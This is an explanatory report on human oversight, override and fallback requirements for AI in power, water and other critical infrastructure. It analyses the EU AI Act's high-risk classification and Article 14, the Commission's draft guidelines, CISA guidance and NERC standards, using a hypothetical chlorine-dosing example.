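# Human oversight, manual override and fallback requirements for AI in critical infrastructure

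## How AI enters infrastructure control, and what oversight, override and fallback mean

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind services that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, gas, heat and transport. Utilities and grid operators run these services from control rooms, through layers of sensors, controllers and software. Most of that software follows rules that engineers wrote, but some now relies on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. Lawmakers, standards bodies and security agencies have responded by requiring that people remain able to supervise such systems, overrule them and run the service without them. The practical question is whether operators can still deliver power and safe water when their AI system fails or they stop trusting it, or whether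 they only have a written plan for doing so.

### From the pump to the control room

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A small pumping station shows the usual arrangement. A sensor measures the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump, compares that level with two limits many times a second and starts or stops the motor. The controller sends its readings to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects data from many stations and displays it on operators' screens. Operators in the control room can change the limits or start the pump remotely. If the communications link fails, the controller typically keeps using the limits it already has, and a technician can drive out and operate the pump with a switch on the cabinet.

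A water treatment works adds filters, chemical dosing and quality monitors, often with only one or two people on shift. Staff in a transmission grid's control room act mostly through other companies. They instruct power stations to raise or lower output, and they order high-voltage switches opened or closed to keep flows within limits. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from a US government laboratory, Kroposki divides the job into scheduling a day ahead, dispatch during the day, and emergency operation, where operators most need help. In his account, an experienced operator looks at the alarms, which can reach 1,000 an hour, recalls a similar case, checks it with a study or simulation, and then issues an instruction.

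The Purdue model, a scheme from the early 1990s, sorts industrial computing into levels by distance from the physical process. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies list established and potential AI uses at each level:

| Level | What sits there | AI uses |
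| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, breakers | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA systems, operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
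| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives, production management | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data together |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. This division is already becoming less clear. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a dashboard from Kroposki's laboratory that runs an AI model on-site to interpret SCADA alarms, which puts generative AI next to the operator's own screens. The dashboard is a research tool, but it is intended for use in control rooms.

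Operators do not always choose the level at which AI enters their systems. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes three routes: a utility builds a model itself, buys a tool that contains one, or installs a field device, such as a smart meter, with one built in. Large utilities can try several products on their own testbeds. Small ones often lack the bargaining power to get a vendor to change anything, and many will adopt the tools anyway for fear of missing savings. CISA adds that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A small water company could therefore acquire a model at level 1 by replacing a worn-out controller.

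### Advisory and closed-loop AI

Whether anyone checks a model's output before it affects equipment matters more for oversight than where the model runs. An advisory AI system makes recommendations or forecasts, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand, and a person or conventional software acts on them. A closed-loop AI system changes equipment settings without a person approving each change, for example by adjusting a chlorine pump every few minutes.

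CISA and its partners make nearly the same distinction, between "passive" and "active" systems. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through the procedure they already use to approve changes to the plant. The agencies urge caution with active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and they advise limiting active control that has no human in the loop. They also say operators should almost certainly not let language models make safety decisions.

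Closed-loop control predates AI and is often unavoidable. A protective relay disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, long before anyone could read an alarm. New kinds of electricity demand add to the need for speed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, has observed very large customers cutting their consumption, and rapid oscillations, within seconds. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a law firm's briefing, this leaves system operators little or no room to respond in real time. Some automatic control therefore has to stay, but AI changes the kind of rule inside the loop. An engineer can work out what a relay will do by reading its settings, which is much harder with a learned model.

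Some tools don't fit clearly under either label. In a mock-up in Kroposki's slides, an operator asks an AI assistant about a disturbance. The assistant reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, then offers a series of steps, each with a yes-or-no prompt. One step reruns a power flow calculation, and another changes the output of generators. This is formally advisory AI, since a person approves every step, but an operator receiving a thousand alarms an hour may approve a change without examining it. The same slides list automation, "especially in emergency condition", among the functions of future control rooms, although operators find it hardest to examine changes during an emergency.

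The problem is less obvious with forecasts. If an AI demand forecast goes straight into a conventional scheduling program, the AI system still counts as advisory because it doesn't control any equipment. But power stations may receive their schedules without anyone having checked the forecast.

### What grid operators have deployed

Electricity is the easiest sector to follow because grid operators publish their software plans, and nearly everything they describe is advisory. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, named two current uses in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how full grid batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other detects anomalies in market prices. The paper presents real-time decision support for operators as a potential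 benefit. It also lists reasons against using language models for critical work, including scarce training data about power systems and a lack of adaptation to physical principles.

California's grid operator started its July 2025 pilot of generative AI with outage management, the job of deciding which lines and plants can come out of service for repair. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described the pilot as the first time a US grid operator had deployed generative AI. The software finds the documents and paragraphs relevant to each decision. "We're not really doing predictions here", one of the people behind it said in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. The software could still mislead an operator by leaving out a relevant document, and the operator would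 have to notice that it was missing.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) works closer to real time. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) reported progress on two tools between November 2025 and March 2026. The first uses machine learning to set reserve, the spare capacity that a grid holds against forecast errors and breakdowns, based on demand, wind and system conditions. Fixed settings had held more reserve than necessary, which added cost. In *National Energy System Operator*, the Smith Institute, which developed the model, says it recommends how much reserve to hold for a given level of risk and shows control room engineers what contributes to the figure. Experts can adjust the level of risk to suit the situation.

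The second tool, the National Dispatch Optimiser, produces advice for the whole system every five minutes. NESO labels only the reserve tool as machine learning, but the people who receive the optimiser's advice face the same demand. In March 2026 the optimiser was running in parallel with the older technology it will replace. While both run, engineers can compare them and return to the older one if necessary. Under NESO's roadmap, the legacy balancing systems will be gone by 2028, and any fallback must then come from elsewhere. NESO is also developing more AI in its *Volta programme*, where it is working with Tapestry, a project in Alphabet's innovation lab, on a "Grand Optimiser" for the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries.

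PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, takes a similar position on who decides. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in October 2026 in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. He listed uses for AI tools including outage planning, forecasting, transformer health and operator training. PJM already uses an AI tool, built with Tapestry, to review applications from new power plants. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is nonetheless funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported in July in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

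These accounts come largely from operators and their suppliers, who have reasons to stress that humans remain in charge. They also come from organisations that direct a grid as a whole. A model inside a relay or a pump controller would belong to a local utility or a vendor, so a grid operator's webinar would not cover it. Stewart and colleagues mention that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, and they give autonomous protection as an example of a high-consequence action that may need fallback and manual conditions. Record-keeping is another weak point. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found in October that uneven or unauditable outputs were limiting wider use, and quoted an expert who thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. Such a utility would struggle to tell whether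 its advisory system had given good advice.

### Oversight, override and fallback at one dosing pump

Four terms recur in the rules, and people often use them as if one implied the next. Human oversight means that people watch an AI system in use, understand its output and can intervene. Override means that a person rejects, reverses or stops what the AI system does and takes control. Fallback operation means running the service without the AI system, using conventional automation, remote manual control or manual operation on site. Fallback capacity is the demonstrated ability to deliver a stated level of service for a stated time without the AI system.

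A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. A water treatment plant treats 10 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 20 kilograms a day. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, while too much can make the water unfit to drink. An AI system estimates the right dose from the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water, and adjusts the dosing pump every few minutes.

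Suppose first that the works has oversight and nothing else. An operator watches the dose on a screen, knows what should determine it and notices it climbing for no good reason. She can intervene by closing the outlet to keep bad water from reaching customers, but she cannot set the dose herself, because the pump accepts settings only from the AI system and nobody has worked out how to dose without it.

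Suppose the pump has a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto", and the works is unattended. Override exists, because any technician can take control from the AI system at once by turning the switch to "hand". But there is no oversight, since nobody is watching the dose and the technician may arrive only after customers complain. The technician also has no fallback without a chart showing what to set the pump to.

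Fallback can operate without a person. Engineers could program the PLC to return to a fixed chlorine dose of 2 milligrams per litre, delivered in proportion to flow, whenever the signal from the AI system stops. The works would then keep running if the AI system crashed. It would not be protected if the AI system kept sending incorrect values, because the PLC would continue to follow them. Nor does anyone know how long the fixed dose would be adequate. Incoming water may need much more chlorine after heavy rain, so a dose that is adequate for six hours of dry weather may be too low during a wet week.

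An operator has to demonstrate fallback capacity. For example, if the vendor disconnected a water works' AI system last spring and staff dosed by hand for 72 hours at full output, with every water sample within limits, the works has evidence that it can maintain that level of service for that long without the AI system. It may still leave the AI system unwatched at night, and its staff may still need the vendor's help to disconnect it. On an ordinary day the works is not in fallback operation, because the AI system is setting the dose.

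A safe state is a condition in which operators can leave equipment without causing harm. If operators stop a water plant's disinfectant pump but let the water flow, customers get water that hasn't been disinfected. If they also close the outlet, nobody drinks unsafe water, but the town relies on its storage tanks until they run dry. Some processes have no safe state that also keeps the service running. For those, a rule that requires a stop button lets operators override the system but does not protect the supply.

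### The main instruments and their force

Four sets of documents carry most of the requirements. They differ in whom they address and in whether anyone has to obey them.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Addressed to | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | June 2024; in force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Providers, who develop and supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them | Yes |
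| NERC reliability standards | NERC, with approval by the US federal energy regulator | Mandatory in the United States since 2007; revised one by one | Registered owners, operators and users of the bulk power system | Yes |
| NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations | NERC | November 2024 | Grid operators | No |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | CISA and eight partner agencies | 3 December 2025 | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | No |

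The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that is both binding and written about AI. Its heavier duties, including human oversight under Article 14, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems that serve as a "safety component", a legal term narrower than its everyday meaning.

The NERC standards bind the companies that run the bulk power system (the high-voltage generation and transmission network), whatever software they use. They cover AI mainly through general duties on operators and control centres. In September 2025 Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and did not expect standards to keep pace with adoption. They also noted that many smaller utilities, which face lighter regulation than large ones, had moved quickly to cloud-based technology and were likely to adopt AI quickly too. The utilities with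 the fewest engineers to operate the system manually may therefore also have the fewest binding rules.

NERC white papers and guidelines are not binding, but they can be an early step toward a binding rule. One example is the guideline on large electricity customers that NERC released in May 2026. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, from the body that oversees compliance with the standards in Texas, describes the guideline as a bridge between NERC's technical papers and future reliability standards. NERC planned to file those standards with the federal regulator by the end of 2026. The November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is still at the technical paper stage.

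The guidance of 3 December 2025 covers the subject most directly. Issued by the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, it recommends that operators have human oversight and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It states that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary", so an operator who ignores it breaks no rule unless a law, a regulator or a contract separately imposes the same requirements.

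*Principles of Operational Technology Cyber Security*, which Australia's cyber security agency published with international partners in October 2024, is separate from that guidance, though the titles are similar and several of the agencies are the same. It covers OT security in general, whether or not a plant uses AI. CISA and its partners refer readers to it for protecting plant data and for network designs that send data out to an AI system without giving that system a standing connection into the plant.

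## Which AI systems the rules cover

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and a system does not count as high-risk just because the service it supports is important. For infrastructure, the classification depends on what the system is for and, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), also on who uses it and what other protection the plant has. The hypothetical chlorine-dosing system is a good test case because a fault in it could make people ill, yet it might not count as high-risk.

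### The test in the AI Act

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that need a safety assessment by an outside body under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which in infrastructure matters mainly for transport. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex, on infrastructure, covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission reads this point as including sewage under water supply but excluding oil, hydrogen and the specifically nuclear parts of nuclear power stations.

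The key term is "safety component", which Article 3(14) defines. Parliament and the Council amended the definition in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component of a product or of an AI system now qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

- It fulfils a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
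- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Both conditions were in the original Act, and only the explanation of "safety function" is new. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the provider determines the intended purpose, which gives suppliers some room to avoid the high-risk class through how they describe a system. The new Article 6(1a) widens that room: a system does not qualify if it serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The new Article 6(1b) narrows it, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies anyway. A supplier therefore cannot remove a dosing controller from the high-risk class just by selling it as a "chemical optimiser". However, Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so an optimiser whose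 failure would wreck a transformer without endangering anyone may fall outside the class.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warned in August that any further narrowing of the definition could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. Article 6(1b) is currently the main protection against this because it depends on what happens when a system fails, not on how the supplier describes the system.

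Recital 55, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, makes it less clear whether the rules cover AI systems that run the infrastructure process itself. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or the health and safety of persons and property, "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one. But the waterworks needs some means of setting the chlorine dose, so on a strict reading of the recital the dosing controller is not a safety component. The definition in Article 3(14) should prevail, because it is binding and a recital only helps to interpret it, but a supplier could still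 cite the recital in good faith.

A provider may also exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. It also does not cover a module that would be exempt on its own but forms part of a larger system, such as a set of cooperating AI agents, whose joint output influences the decision.

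Software that only retrieves documents for an outage planner, like the software California's grid operator is piloting, could qualify as preparatory, but software that recommended which outage to approve could not, because the Commission treats a specific recommendation as decisive. The exemption probably matters little in infrastructure. Its conditions suit systems that handle case files, such as visa or benefit applications, and a system limited enough to meet one of them will seldom be a safety component. The Commission's chapter on infrastructure gives no example of a system that is exempt on these grounds.

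A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. A provider that decides its system is not a safety component seems to have neither duty, because the system never fell under Annex III. Most infrastructure suppliers will make that second decision, and a regulator may never learn of it.

### How the Commission reads the test

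The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and that the final version is due by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted it. Parliament and the Council changed the definition of safety component after the draft came out, so the Commission will have to revise the draft.

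Even the final version of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding. In the general chapter, the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow the guidelines.

The central test in the Commission's draft (paragraphs 180 to 184) is whether the AI system itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm to people or damage to property. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. The system must also perform at least one of six functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, controlling or limiting harm, mitigating its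 consequences, or supervising another system that has a safety function.

The Commission's reading is narrower than the law in two respects. Under Recital 55, a component can protect either the infrastructure's physical integrity or people and property, whereas the Commission requires it to protect people by protecting the infrastructure. The Commission's reading also leaves little room for the second condition in Article 3(14), under which a component can qualify because of the effects of its failure, whatever its purpose.

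Both differences matter for the dosing pump. Wrong chlorine doses harm the people who drink the water but not the pipes, so it is unclear whether the dosing controller protects "physical integrity". Under Article 3(14) and the new Article 6(1b), it should qualify easily because its failure would endanger health. This discrepancy is probably the most important thing for the Commission to fix in the final version, because mistakes by AI systems that control a process reach the public fastest.

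#### Only for critical entities

In paragraph 190, the Commission adds a condition that Annex III does not spell out. An infrastructure AI system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a critical entity, meaning an operator that a member state has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running. The Commission's reason is that the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from that directive. This inference is open to challenge because the directive defines critical infrastructure by whether an asset is necessary for an essential service, not by whether its owner is on a national list. In addition, "critical" describes only digital infrastructure in the operative words of Annex III, point 2.

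If the Commission's reading stands, identical dosing systems can have different legal status in neighbouring towns. Suppose the regional water company is a critical entity and a small municipal works is not. Article 14 would then require human oversight of the regional company's system but not of the same software at the municipal works. There is a case for sparing small operators the paperwork, and a failure there affects fewer people, but a supplier's small size does not make its customers any safer.

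The provider must classify its system before selling it, but may not know that an operator is a critical entity because that status may be confidential. The Commission replies that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard for everyone, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its purchasing documents without revealing why. Large buyers can probably do this, but a small company that turns out to be a critical entity may lack the bargaining power.

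#### No exemption for adding a person

The Commission says in paragraphs 70 and 71 that a human approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a system's purpose stays the same whether or not someone checks its output. The degree of human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory under Article 6(3), but requiring a person to be present is not enough to obtain the exemption.

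A provider cannot avoid Article 14 by promising human oversight. This is right, because the article exists to make oversight effective, and a provider that could avoid it this way would never have to show that the oversight worked. It also means that advisory AI can be high-risk, though the Commission does not apply this consistently in its examples.

### The draft's own examples

The Commission sorts about two dozen infrastructure systems into those inside and outside the high-risk class. Several of them do similar jobs and land on opposite sides:

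| Job | Inside the high-risk class | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data | Supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Flags anomalies for an operator to check, or for later improvements |
| Managing road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes |
| Predicting maintenance | Detects worn parts whose neglect may directly lead to physical harm | Predicts maintenance on roads or gas pipelines that have other safeguards |
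| Warning of trouble | Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Warns a grid control centre of an impending outage |
| Watching a site | Cameras, radar and drones that protect the perimeter | Patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect |

In the clearest pair of examples, AI that adjusts traffic lights acts directly on something that can cause a collision, while a platform that only produces flow statistics does not. This pair roughly fits a rule that covers closed-loop AI and excludes advisory AI, but not all the examples do. The Commission also treats as covered a water pressure sensor and a real-time translation tool that helps transport staff communicate with drivers and passengers, although neither changes any equipment settings.

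The anomaly detectors are harder to tell apart. Both find unusual patterns in data from a running grid and leave the decision to a person. A sensible distinction would be between software that informs a decision now and software that analyses past data for later improvements. The Commission partly relies on this distinction, but its excluded example also covers detection "when operating electricity grids", with a human operator checking the results. A vendor could describe the same product either way, and whether Article 14 applies could depend on the description.

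The Commission excludes the outage warning system because it is only one precaution among others, it does not act by itself, and a false alarm does not cause an outage. The last reason is true, but it addresses only the less dangerous kind of error. A warning system does most harm when it fails to warn, particularly if operators have come to rely on it and no longer look for the signs themselves. The Commission recognises this danger in another example, an AI system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges. The rules cover that system because a failure could mean that nobody detects a potential collapse in time.

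The Commission's point that the outage system does not act by itself is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 70. If human involvement has no effect on classification, it should not matter that the control room decides what to do with the warning. It is fair to reply that the Commission is describing the system's function here, not the presence of a person, but the pressure sensor also only informs people or other equipment.

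The Commission excludes forecasts of grid imbalance, for example over 15-minute intervals, because it sees no direct link between the forecasting system and the harm. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players and the operator, cause poor dispatch, affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply. The exclusion is defensible for a single forecast, since the grid's reserve absorbs forecast errors. It is less convincing for an AI tool that sets the reserve, like the one Britain's system operator is developing. If an EU operator used such a tool, the tool's errors would reduce the reserve available to absorb other errors. The supplier could still describe the tool's purpose as saving money on unnecessary reserve.

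Predictive maintenance is one of the six safety functions, but it also appears twice among the exclusions, for a road system and a gas pipeline. The road system is only one measure among several, and the pipeline's other safety systems stay "independently operational". The Commission treats the infrastructure's ability to run safely without the AI system as a reason to exclude it. In the bridge example, the bridges do not need the AI system either, but the Commission calls it an additional safety component, comparable to an emergency button. Recital 55 supports the bridge reasoning because it describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without.

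### When a backup counts against coverage

In paragraph 186, the Commission says that when deciding whether an AI system is a safety component, "one should take into consideration the availability of a redundant or backup system". The backup must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and be able to prevent the harm. The Commission does not state whether a backup counts for or against classifying the AI system as a safety component, but the gas pipeline example leaves little doubt that a working backup counts against it.

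That creates a problem for anyone who wants operators to have both oversight and a fallback. The argument runs as follows:

1. The duty of human oversight in Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems.
2. Under Annex III, an AI system in a water, energy or road service is high-risk only if it is a safety component.
3. Under paragraph 186, a suitable backup is a reason to conclude that the AI system is not a safety component.
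4. A backup can therefore take an AI system outside Article 14.
5. No provision of the Act requires the operator of a system outside the high-risk class to keep, maintain or test that backup.
6. The operator can therefore let the backup decay, or remove it, and end up with neither a duty of oversight nor a working fallback.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. A good backup may keep a system's failure from endangering people, but it has much less bearing on whether the system fulfils a safety function, which under the amended Article 3(14) depends on the system's intended purpose. A smoke detector is still meant to prevent harm when there is a second detector in the room. On this view, paragraph 186 could only help systems that would otherwise qualify because of what happens when they fail. But those include most closed-loop process control, so the argument would still apply to the dosing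 pump.

Not every fallback would count as a system that directly protects the plant. An independent relay or a mechanical valve that closes at a set pressure does, but a wall chart and two technicians who can dose by hand probably do not. So the problem arises mainly with automatic backups, and an operator whose only fallback is its staff would gain little from paragraph 186.

Premise 5 holds under the Act, but other laws weaken it. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it applies only to high-risk systems and doesn't make backups compulsory. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Removing a relay elsewhere in the plant would not obviously change the AI system's purpose. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires critical entities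 to take measures to withstand and recover from incidents, but an operator could meet this general duty while retiring the particular backup that justified the exclusion.

The best reply is that a system with a backup poses less risk. Parliament and the Council built the Act around risk, and much of a plant's protection comes from conventional equipment that works faster and more reliably than a person watching a screen. If a hard-wired relay will disconnect the line whatever the AI system does, a duty to supervise the AI system adds cost but little safety. It could also discourage operators from adding an AI monitor to their existing protection. This reply is convincing for a plant with an independent, well-maintained relay.

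The reply depends on the backup staying in place, but the provider classifies the system before it goes on the market. An EU operator might keep its older software for the first few years and then retire it, as Britain's system operator plans to do. It would then lose that backup, even though the AI system and its stated purpose had not changed.

Suppliers and the Commission could close much of this gap without changing the law. The Commission accepts that a system's intended purpose includes its context and conditions of use. A supplier that relied on a backup could write it into those conditions, for example by stating that the dosing controller is only for plants with an independent chlorine monitor that closes the outlet. An operator that removed the monitor would then be using the system outside its intended purpose, and Article 25 could apply. The Commission could ask suppliers to include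 such conditions in the final version of paragraph 186.

### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In the amending regulation, the European Union postponed the sections of the Act that contain the classification rule, the oversight requirement and the duties of providers and deployers. For systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which includes the infrastructure entry, these sections apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

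The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

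Many systems will stay exempt after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this exemption to whole product lines. A supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. In 2032, a water company could therefore install a dosing controller of a model first sold in 2026 with no duty under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include those of some municipal utilities.

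Infrastructure equipment often stays in service for decades, so this exemption could last a long time. Its limits are unclear for machine learning, because a supplier that retrains a model on new data may change the model's behaviour a great deal without changing the hardware or program code. Regulators will have to decide whether that is a significant change in design.

The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules could cover AI safety functions that a manufacturer builds into a pump or compressor.

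### North America: duties without an AI test

Each North American reliability standard names the functions it applies to, such as transmission operator or balancing authority (the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal in an area), and where necessary the facilities it covers. The general threshold for facilities is 100 kilovolts, with listed inclusions and exclusions. The standards have no category like high-risk AI, so a company that performs one of these functions has the same duties whether its software uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

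NERC's cyber security standards contain the closest equivalent to the EU's test. Under NERC's glossary, they cover a programmable device if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. An AI tool that operators depend on from minute to minute could meet this test, while a day-ahead forecast probably would not. Companies applying the test must ignore redundancy in the affected facilities, systems and equipment, so having a spare does not exempt them from the standards. This is nearly the opposite of paragraph 186. However, the standards impose security duties and do not require companies to supervise the AI system's decisions.

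Attaching duties to functions avoids most of the difficulties in the Commission's examples. Nobody has to decide whether an anomaly detector is advisory or protective, and a supplier's description of its product doesn't affect which duties apply. The drawback is that the standards contain no duties aimed at the particular weaknesses of learned models, such as output that operators cannot explain. They also cover only the bulk power system, which excludes city water supplies and most local distribution lines.

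In 2026, AI prompted NERC to start making new rules, which concern data centres as electrical loads. NERC reports that a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in July 2024 led data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup power almost at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus. NERC's May 2026 guideline on large loads deals with this kind of risk, and the binding standards due to follow would address how very large customers affect the grid. Those standards would not place any new duty on a control room that installed an AI dispatch assistant.

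## The duty to supervise: human oversight in law and guidance

When a law or guideline calls for human oversight, it can mean any of three arrangements. They take very different amounts of work and protect against different failures, as the example of the chlorine-dosing pump shows.

Under prior approval, the AI system proposes a dose and nothing changes until an operator accepts it. If it proposes a dose every five minutes, the operator makes 288 decisions a day. Under live monitoring, the AI system changes the dose itself while an operator watches and can step in. This takes less routine work, but some of a bad dose will already be in the water by the time the operator sees it. Under periodic review, an engineer checks the previous week's doses. The review may reveal a slow drift that nobody would notice from minute to minute, but it comes too late to protect people who have already drunk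 the water.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider can meet this design duty even if nobody actually supervises the system.

The word "effectively" makes compliance difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective oversight with requirements that testers can check against a threshold or a list, such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy. An inspector can easily confirm that a dosing screen shows the current dose, but whether a night operator would notice a wrong dose also depends on her training, how many other alarms she has and how tired she is.

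Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Keeping the service running is not one of the aims. An operator who stops the dosing system and closes the outlet has dealt with the risk of unsafe water. Paragraph 2 does not cover the town's resulting loss of supply unless that loss endangers health.

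Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the dosing controller, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the AI system's dose next to a reading from an independent chlorine monitor. A measure for the deployer might be to have a trained person on duty whenever the controller is running.

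That instruction would cost the supplier almost nothing but would be expensive for the waterworks. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. A works with one or two people on shift might buy the system and never follow the instruction properly. The main weakness of paragraph 3 is that a provider can satisfy it on paper with measures its smaller customers can't afford.

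Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The first three points concern understanding:

- (a) They must properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- (b) They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations.
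- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.

Points (d) and (e) add the ability to override and to stop the system. The provider must enable all five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue that a simple system needs less.

Points (a) and (c) require more than they appear to, even for a simple alarm. Suppose a detector checks the dosing data every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. It catches all five real faults that occur each year and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. The operator will get about 1,050 false alarms and five true ones. If she knows only that the detector is right 99% of the time, she will greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true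 ones. Article 14 does not mention this comparison, but a provider that leaves it out of the instructions has arguably not enabled anyone to interpret the output.

Point (b) is the weakest of the three because it requires only awareness. A provider could meet it with a paragraph in the manual. Experiments can test whether such warnings change what operators do.

Article 14 strictly requires prior approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Parliament and the Council could have written a similar rule for power or water but chose not to.

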